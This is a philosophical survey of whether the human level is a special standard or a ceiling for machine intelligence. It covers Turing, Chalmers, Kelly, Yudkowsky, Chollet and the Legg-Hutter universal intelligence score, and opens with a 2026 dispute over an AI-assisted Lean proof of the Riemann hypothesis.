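# Is the Human Level a Special Limit or Standard for Machine Intelligence?

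## What does it mean to take humans as the reference point for intelligence?

Anthropocentrism about intelligence means taking humans as the central reference point when judging what intelligence is, how it works or how far it can go. It matters most in the debate over whether machines can become more intelligent than people. That debate took its modern form when the mathematician Alan Turing asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) whether machines can think. People in the debate use humans as the standard for measuring intelligence, as the model of how intelligence has to work, or as the highest level intelligence can reach. Some argue for using humans in this way, while others assume it.

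A dispute from November 2026 depends on taking humans as the reference point. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved for 167 years. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct. However, hardly anyone can read it. It runs to about 60,000 pages when written as a paper, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

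In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to remember the proof as the turning point when it became clear that AI had passed humans in what may be their hardest mental work. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede reply that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs give people no such insight. They and Yates disagree about what counts as a proof, but hardly at all about what Alpöge and Claude produced.

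Suppose someone applied De Toffoli and Duede's criterion for proofs, that a result counts only once humans understand it, to intelligence in general. Nobody could then credit a machine with mathematics beyond human understanding, however many theorems it proved. De Toffoli and Duede do not themselves claim that machines could never be more intelligent than humans. Someone who counts correct results, as Yates does, could give the machine credit. These two people could agree about every line of the code and still disagree about whether any machine could surpass us. The Chinese scholar Chen Jing, in 环球网's *“AI破解黎曼猜想”，好事还是坏事？* (2026), an exchange on whether the proof is good or bad news, calls it anthropocentrism to reject a truth merely because human brains cannot follow the argument for it. Calling the standard anthropocentric does not settle much, since De Toffoli and Duede have a reason for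 it: when people can follow a proof, they can check the result without having to trust anyone.

### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. A working definition is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers chooses to judge intelligence wholly by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

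Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that is roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the term this way, with the median human as the standard. The group expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already exceed people in many respects and mainly lack generality. OpenAI has instead described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects this and many other rival definitions.

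A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field of interest. In the longer passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), he adds that the definition leaves open how the superintelligence is built and whether it has conscious experience.

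These definitions all set the level by comparison with people, who, as Genewein and colleagues note, become more capable as their tools improve. At the extreme, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore propose a fixed standard, under which a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

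A further worry is that "more intelligent" may not mean anything definite. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to assume, without much discussion of intelligence, that it has a single dimension, so that any two agents have a definite ranking. Chalmers openly makes a similar assumption for simplicity. This is a good objection to calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person. It has less force against Good and Bostrom, because their definitions compare performance activity by activity. A machine that outdid humans at every task would rank above them however we weighted the tasks, so the comparison doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

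### The measurement, mechanism and limit claims

The measurement claim is that intelligence has to be measured by reference to humans and human tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet accepts it, though he allows that intelligences very different from ours could exist. The claim is stronger than a decision to use a human yardstick for convenience, as Genewein and colleagues do. Someone can make that decision and still think other yardsticks are possible.

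The mechanism claim is that real intelligence must work the way human thinking does. The history of computer chess gives an example. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that people considered skill at chess a good measure of intelligence until chess engines beat the masters "mindlessly", by searching mechanically through possible moves. People then largely abandoned the test. The engines had won, so anyone who refused to call them intelligent because they searched mechanically was judging their method. Critics call such a refusal mechanistic chauvinism.

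The limit claim is that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible. If so, machines could be expected to level off around the human level. Genewein and colleagues consider such a plateau unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. A narrower claim concerns machines alone. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. If he was right, machines have a ceiling, but a biological species might still be more intelligent than humans.

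A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) represents each mind as a point in a space of abilities. A mind's overall competence is its distance from the origin, and its strangeness is its distance from the human point. In an invented example with only two abilities, the human is at (3, 4) and has a competence of 5. A machine at (5, 0) has the same competence but is about 4.5 units from the human. A machine at (3.6, 4.8) has a competence of 6 and is only 1 unit away, so it is both more capable than the first machine and more like us. In this picture, the mechanism claim disqualifies points too far from the human, and the limit claim rules out competences much above 5 in any direction. The measurement claim is about how anyone could find out the coordinates.

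People also accept some of these claims while rejecting others in practice. Chollet accepts the measurement claim but is open to minds very unlike ours. Bostrom measures intelligence against humans but rejects both the mechanism claim and the limit claim. Somebody who insists that intelligence must work as it does in people can still accept one of Chalmers's arguments for machines more intelligent than any human, because it starts from a close simulation of a human brain, which would think as we do. Conversely, a person might measure intelligence by a formal score that makes no reference to humans, accept any mechanism that scores well, and still believe that physics leaves little room above us. Chalmers thinks this last belief is probably false, but it is coherent.

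Anthropocentrism can be confused with anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to something without enough evidence that it has them, as when a user takes a chatbot's fluent apology as a sign of remorse. Anthropomorphism tends to make machines seem more like us, while anthropocentrism often makes them seem inferior. The same person can do both, by assuming that any mind must be like a human one and then attributing such a mind to any machine that talks well.

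The other idea is the moral importance of humans. A person may think that machines will outthink us and still believe that human interests should come first. Klowden and Tao argue that AI development must remain centred on humans, and in the same paper they say that AI's success in mathematics obliges us to re-evaluate what intelligence is. Good also treated whether a machine could feel pain as a separate ethical problem.

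### Assumptions and conclusions

A claim is an assumption in someone's reasoning if they use it as a premise and let no evidence count against it. It is a conclusion if they infer it from something else and the inference could have come out otherwise. The claim that no machine will ever be more intelligent than a human can be either. One person might reach it by comparing brains with what physics permits, and more accurate figures could change their mind. Another might hold it fixed and adjust everything else to fit, so that they stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it.

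It can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone who drops a test of intelligence is dodging the result or has learned that the test was poor. Klowden and Tao point out that conversation, like chess, lost its standing as a test once machines could do it. Modern language models effectively pass Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a human. They ask whether people would have to move the goalposts yet again if machines came to explain and defend their own creative work. But dropping a test can be reasonable. Chess engines may have shown that searching through moves is enough to win at chess, and therefore that chess was a poor test all along. A better sign of whether someone is dodging is whether they can name, in advance, a result that would change their mind.

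The physicist David Deutsch draws heavily on the human case in setting a demanding standard for general intelligence, but a machine could meet it. He holds that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing one's own motivations, and that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* reports. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

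Prior belief can also affect how people judge the evidence. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports an experiment in which most participants rated texts by human authors more favourably, and their views of AI's logical ability correlated closely with whether they believed machines can think like humans. The paper concludes that belief shapes perception, but the correlation would also fit the reverse order, in which people who find AI's reasoning weak decide that machines cannot think. Enthusiasts can be biased in the same way as sceptics, for example if they treat every missed forecast of superintelligence as a short delay, so that nothing could change their belief.

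Calling a belief an assumption describes how a person holds it, and the belief may still be true. No evidence counts against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence either, but a definition only fixes the meaning of a word. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without supposing that horses set a limit on engines. It would be a mistake to move from using humans as the unit to treating them as the maximum.

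### Turing's theological and "heads in the sand" objections

Turing replied to nine objections to the idea that machines can think, and two of them are based on the assumption that humans are superior. Because these two objections rule out any thinking machine, they also rule out one that thinks better than we do.

According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted no part of this, but he answered in theological terms. He argued that the objection restricts God's omnipotence, because God could surely give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, perhaps along with a brain improved enough to serve it. God could likewise give a soul to a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children, since they would be providing a home for a soul that God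 creates. Turing also recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted scripture against the idea that the Earth moves.

The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most people who think about the question. In his view, we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then we could not lose our position. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He thought the argument called for consolation more than refutation.

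Turing's explanation of his opponents' motives does not show that machines can think, since people can be right about something they also want to be true. He later wrote that people who object on mathematical grounds would, he thought, mostly accept his test as a basis for discussion, whereas those who hold the theological or the "heads in the sand" view "would probably not be interested in any criteria". A view held without interest in any criteria is very nearly an assumption. The theological objection does infer a conclusion about machines from a doctrine about souls, but nothing a machine did could count for or against that doctrine.

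Turing treated a third group differently, those who say that a machine will never be kind, fall in love or do something really new. He suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, clumsy and built for narrow purposes. Their conclusion at least rests on evidence, though the sample is poor. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

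### Whether, when and how fast

Whether machines can exceed humans is a different question from when they will do so. Chalmers reports that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would arrive by 2021. Neither prediction came true. This counts against the methods behind the forecasts, but only weakly, if at all, against the possibility that machines can exceed humans.

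The best-known recent criticism concerns a further question, how fast machines would improve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad answers that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, computer hardware capacity kept doubling steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

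But Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and he does not call even an intelligence explosion physically impossible. Slow growth gives little support to the claim that the human level is a limit. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and almost 350 years if it grew at 2 per cent a year. The slower rate is no explosion, but it would still carry machines far past any fixed human level. Thorstad also warns that rapid growth often flattens out, as world population is now expected to do. This would support the limit claim only if growth flattened out at or near the human level, and diminishing returns to research are not enough reason to expect that to happen there rather than at a much higher level.

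## Which side carries the burden of proof about a human limit?

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that people who expect superhuman AI have never shown that there is room for it. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he disputes the assumption that intelligence can grow without limit. He says that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is presumably finite too. He asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" and suggests that humans might be at or just below the maximum.

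Kelly's physics is debatable, since nobody knows whether space is finite, but his conclusion is reasonable enough. However, a finite limit can be very high. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, but light is about 25 million times faster than the best sprinters. Kelly's argument supports a limit somewhere, but it doesn't establish the limit claim, which puts that limit at or near the human level.

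Kelly's question is still fair to ask anyone who is confident that the limit on intelligence is far above the human level. But a lack of evidence for a high limit isn't evidence for a low one, and a person can suspend judgement. Kelly doesn't quite suspend judgement, since he compares belief in a superhuman AI takeover to a religious belief. He also doesn't think that humans are best at everything. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, and he expects machines to exceed us in many kinds of thinking, though no single machine will do everything better. He places the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, much as the Earth sits at the edge of a galaxy. It would be quite a coincidence if that corner were also where intelligence reaches its maximum.

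The burden of proof falls on whichever claim is less plausible to begin with. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, and he calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is implausible before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. He is challenging claims of rapid growth. Whether intelligence can exceed the human level at all is a much more modest question, and the main replies to Kelly try to show that a ceiling at the human level is implausible.

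### The mediocrity argument

According to the mediocrity argument, people have repeatedly been wrong to believe that humans occupy a special place, so we should not expect to be special in intelligence either. The idea predates Copernicus. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, recall that the twelfth-century Jewish scholar Maimonides called humans "just a drop in the bucket". The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the usual modern version in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes, and AI will probably show that human intelligence is nothing special.

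Walsh was not replying to sceptics like Kelly, however. He was criticising Bostrom's prediction that machines will pass the human level soon after reaching it. If the human level is nothing special, there is no reason to think that runaway improvement starts there. Enthusiasts answer that it is special, because humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes we are intelligent enough to set off the process, which is what they were supposed to prove. He is equally cautious about limits. He sees no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limit of intelligence, and little reason to suppose that the limit is far beyond us. (He did expect superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.)

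In *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology* (1974), the physicist Brandon Carter had already warned against taking mediocrity too far, objecting to "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), he described anthropocentrism and its opposite as equally unjustifiable. Our situation need not be central, but it has to be privileged to some extent, because we could only exist where conditions allowed it. Anyone who generalises from our case has to allow for an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

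Carter illustrates selection effects with a barn that is losing wheat. The owner thinks that mice and rats are equally likely to be the main culprits, sets a trap and catches a mouse. This looks like evidence against rats. But if the trap is too small to catch a rat, a mouse would almost certainly have turned up first either way. The general rule, for two theories A and B and some evidence E, is

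P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

With the small trap, the ratio in the first bracket is about 1, so the owner should believe what he believed before.

The same reasoning applies to intelligence. The fact that we know of no species on Earth more intelligent than our own is very weak evidence that the ceiling is at the human level. Only a fairly intelligent species could raise the question, and if a planet has just one such species, that species will be the most intelligent one there. We would therefore be about as likely to find ourselves at the top if the ceiling were far above us, unless evolution would already have produced greater intelligence if it could.

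The mediocrity argument also has a problem, because it treats humans as a random sample of minds, when we are the most capable species known on Earth and the one asking the question. Bostrom has proposed that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in their "reference class", and Rodemann and colleagues discuss how hard it is to choose that class well. Humans are plainly not typical of all animals on Earth, and a class of beings known to wonder about the limits of intelligence would contain only us. Even if we guessed that we are near the middle of a class of all such beings in the universe, that would not tell us where the limit is, because every civilisation might have reached the same one, in which case a typical mind would also be at the limit.

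Humans have tended to overrate their own place in the world, as Turing suspected his critics of doing, so a belief that we are at the top deserves suspicion when nobody offers evidence for it. But this record is somewhat selective, because people remember Copernicus and Darwin for overturning flattering beliefs and leave out the ways in which humans really are unusual, such as being the only known species that does science.

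### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky replies to the limit claim in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, by redrawing the scale of intelligence. He says people ordinarily use a line that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, which he considers parochial. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He measures distance by difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he says that they differ by "engine tweaks" at most and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart.

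When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". This astonished Yudkowsky, who had grown up imagining planet-sized computers at that end. He concedes that arguing from such computers is generalising from fiction. He does have some real evidence that brains leave room for improvement. A person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. But this concerns one narrow skill, and Yudkowsky did not derive the long empty stretch he drew to the right of Einstein.

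The closeness of the two human points is also open to challenge. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds that the human range looks wide when measured by performance instead of brain design. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. People with similar brains can perform differently, just as runners with nearly identical bodies can differ fourfold in speed over a mile.

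AI Impacts compares the human range only with the space below it, and leaves open how far the space above us extends. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that in some tasks, such as chess, the best humans seem closer to perfect play than to the median human. If that were true of thinking in general, Hofstadter would be right about Einstein, and Kelly's suggestion of a nearby limit would look more plausible. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, and it is much less clear that science has anything similar.

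### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers has an argument that does not depend on where humans rank among other minds. His extension premise is that if there is AI at least as intelligent as an average human, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, unless something prevents people from building it. By "soon" he means within decades. Disasters, lack of interest or a deliberate ban could all prevent it. Chalmers supports the premise in three steps:

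1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method, which is a method they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. If they use an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

He concentrates on the first step because he thinks the second and third follow from the definition. Some methods fail the test. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain is doubtful too, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. He finds programming, machine learning and artificial evolution more promising, since people can improve almost every program after writing it. If simulated brains came first, they could help us look for an extendible method.

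But a method only counts as extendible if there are more intelligent systems for it to produce. Someone who accepts the limit claim will therefore reject the first step, and we cannot refute them by appealing to the definition. Chalmers recognises this and lists the ways an opponent might resist: humans may be as intelligent as any system could be; we may be at a local maximum, with no easy path to anything better; or our ability to create intelligence may stop at exactly our own level. He thinks these ideas are not very plausible in advance. The space of possible minds has so many dimensions that some path upwards probably exists, and designers can leap to a distant design as well as improve an existing one gradually. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound.

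Walsh replies to Chalmers that learning algorithms often reach a plateau on a task, after which no amount of adjustment helps. He adds that human designers, not the algorithms themselves, made the improvements in deep learning. This is a good objection to the idea that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. But the extension premise is a much weaker claim, because it doesn't specify whether people or machines make the improvements.

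The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the premise more directly in a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. According to Awret's summary in *Introduction* (2012), McDermott denied that people can count on extending either software or hardware, partly because hardware breakthroughs are unpredictable. He also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that this last point is irrelevant, because "small finite extendibility is enough" to get past the human level. He admits that he has no knockdown argument for machines far more intelligent than us. But McDermott had granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close.

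The size of the extension needed depends on the width of the human range, and Yudkowsky and AI Impacts disagree about that width. Suppose a machine starts at the average human level and its successive improvements are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, a pattern Chalmers uses to illustrate diminishing returns. The machine levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. It overtakes everyone if the most intelligent human is 10 per cent above average, but if the figure is 50 per cent, it never catches up and its builders will need another method.

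Chalmers also offers an argument for the case where human thinking is already close to the best possible. He imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Walsh warns that speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But humans can already do research, so a machine that ran human-quality thought at that speed would outperform us at many tasks, even if none of its individual thoughts was beyond us.

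### Where would the ceiling be?

A simple calculation seems to support the view that intelligence can exceed the human range. Suppose the average human scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, the most intelligent human scores 1.5, and the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 11. The chance that the ceiling falls within the human range is then 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 per cent.

Strictly, the ceiling can't be lower than the most intelligent person who already exists. The chance that it lies within half a unit above that person is 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5.3 per cent, so correcting for this makes little difference.

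The choice of scale makes much more difference, because a probability spread evenly on one scale is uneven on another. An even spread seems natural for someone who has no idea where the ceiling is. If a mind's score is also its speed at solving a certain problem, and the average human takes 60 minutes, then the most intelligent human takes 40 minutes and a mind scoring 11 takes about five and a half. Someone who doesn't know the ceiling might treat every shortest possible time between 60 and 5.5 minutes as equally likely. The chance that it falls between 60 and 40 minutes is then about 37 per cent, even though only the scale has changed.

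| Quantity over which the probability is spread evenly | Human range | Whole range | Chance of a ceiling in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 11 | 5% |
| Square of the score | 1 to 2.25 | 1 to 121 | 1% |
| Logarithm of the score | 0 to 0.41 | 0 to 2.40 | 17% |
| Solving time in minutes | 60 to 40 | 60 to 5.5 | 37% |

The 10 units were also an assumption. The original figure would be 50 per cent if the ceiling had to lie within 1 unit of the average, and 0.5 per cent if it could lie anywhere within 100 units. So anyone who uses this calculation to deny a human limit has mostly assumed the answer, by starting with plenty of room above us and a scale on which humans take up little of it.

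Chalmers notices a related problem in his own argument for superintelligence. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well. This helps when we compare a mouse with a human, but our intuitions about minds far above us are much less reliable.

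But rescaling does not change the order of minds, so a machine that outperforms every human on one of these scales does so on all of them. The choice of scale therefore affects arguments based on distance, such as Yudkowsky's picture and the 5 per cent, but not Chalmers's claim that people will be able to improve on a human-level machine.

### What each side would need to show

Chalmers places burdens on both sides of the debate about an intelligence explosion. Opponents should say which obstacle they expect, and proponents should argue that no such obstacle will arise. For the narrower question of a human limit, the burdens are unequal. Someone who says that machines could surpass us needs only one workable route to a system somewhat better than the best humans, and doesn't have to know where the ceiling on intelligence is. Someone who predicts minds as far above us as we are above mice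 has to show much more, including that the ceiling is high enough. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence applies in full to anyone who also predicts that such minds will arrive quickly.

Defenders of the limit claim need to identify a barrier without first assuming that humans are at it. For example, they might calculate the best performance that physics or computation allows and find that people nearly reach it. They would also have to explain why more memory, more speed or many copies working together could not take a machine past us. Kelly's version is weaker, since he allows machines to beat us at many things separately. He would need to show that the trade-offs between abilities are so severe that no machine could beat us at all of them, even with faster or larger hardware.

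A single machine that outperformed people in every area would answer Kelly's question. Repeated failures to build one would be some evidence for a human limit, but the builders might also have been using poor methods. Defenders of the limit would therefore still have to explain why every method stops at the human level.

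## Can intelligence be measured without using humans as the standard?

Any claim about how far intelligence could rise above the human level depends on a way to measure intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that for now the measure has to be human-based. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He thinks skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

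Chollet's argument for a human standard has four steps:

1. We can only measure intelligence over some range of tasks, because a method that suits one range may do badly on another.
2. Human intelligence covers a broad range, but most conceivable tasks lie outside it.
3. The tasks that matter to humans are the only range that we can meaningfully assess at present.
4. Researchers should therefore test AI on human tasks and compare it with human intelligence. A human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

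He supports the second step by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point.

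This example also weakens the third step. People are bad at finding the longest route, but anyone can add up the distances and see which of two routes is longer. So we can assess performance at some tasks we do badly ourselves.

The fourth step combines human tasks with human performance, but the two can be separated. A researcher could give a machine a human task and record its time in seconds without knowing how long people take. Chollet wants the comparison with people because he aims to build human-like intelligence. To try to make it fair, his test, ARC, relies only on knowledge that he thinks humans are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. The comparison is sensible given his aim, but someone who only wants to know what a machine can do needs it less.

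Chollet uses humans as the standard for intelligence, but he sees no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. He allows that machines might also learn a broader range of tasks than we do.

### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes one of the approaches Chollet rejects, and describes its measure as in no way anthropocentric. It starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This applies equally whether the agent is a person, an animal or a program. The agent takes actions, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its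 guess.

The score adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
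- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, or Legg-Hutter score.

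Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

Suppose there were only three environments, with these complexities and rewards:

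| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.28. The specialist performs perfectly in the complex environment but scores only about 0.07. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

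AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by assigning every computable environment a probability equal to its weight above. It updates these probabilities as observations come in, and always chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. No agent can score higher, because the score is itself an expected reward under the same weights.

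AIXI can still fail in some environments. Suppose that the three environments look identical at first and the agent must pull one of two levers. The first lever gives a reward of 1 in the simple environment and nothing in the others, while the second gives a reward of 1 in the medium and complex environments and nothing in the simple one. The first lever is worth 0.25 and the second about 0.16, so AIXI pulls the first and gets nothing if it is in the medium or complex environment.

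AIXI is at the top of the scale by construction, and no computer could run it, so we can learn little from it about how far above humans a real machine could get. Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wonder whether we would do as well in more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

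### Problems with a universal score

No one can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though they can only check for some regularities. Testers could likewise estimate the score by trying an agent on a sample of environments. However, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

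Genewein and colleagues, whose group includes Legg and Hutter, respond by not using the score literally. Programs can approximate AIXI and get better with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. The group uses the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with superintelligence well above AGI. That is a reasonable use of a theoretical definition, but comparing an actual machine with people still requires another test.

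The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Switching to another machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This does little harm when the task is only to predict a sequence, because it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. But in an intelligence score, a change of just three bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight. If another machine gave the simple environment in the table a complexity of 5 and the complex one a complexity of 2, the specialist would score 0.27 and the generalist 0.15.

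Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be large. They constructed weights that make AIXI assign a probability close to 1 to never receiving another reward if it departs from some arbitrary way of behaving. AIXI therefore keeps behaving that way unless its expected reward is already very low, and never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction. Depending on the weights, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable way of behaving can score close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter and Legg had earlier listed objectivity among its advantages.

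We could require the reference machine to be natural, but if "natural" means easy to translate into some machine that we already trust, we still have to choose the trusted machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Genewein and colleagues reply that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, since any of these machines can imitate any other, though they accept that it may matter in practice. But Leike and Hutter's results hold even though the machines can imitate each other. Leike and Hutter did deliberately choose weights that cause problems, and Legg and Hutter found that natural choices made little difference to the ranking of the simple agents they considered. Reasonable reference machines might therefore rank most agents similarly, but people currently judge which machines are reasonable.

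It is also unclear why average performance across all computable worlds should matter in ours. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

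Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", or just give those tasks more weight. They warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It would also bring their position close to Chollet's, because humans would again be choosing the tasks. Unlike Chollet, though, they could still use the best possible performance on those tasks as the standard of comparison, instead of human performance.

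### The moving human baseline

A human standard is also problematic because human performance is "a moving target", so Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their comparison to the technology of 2010. They add that a superintelligence should do the experts' work in perhaps a tenth of the time.

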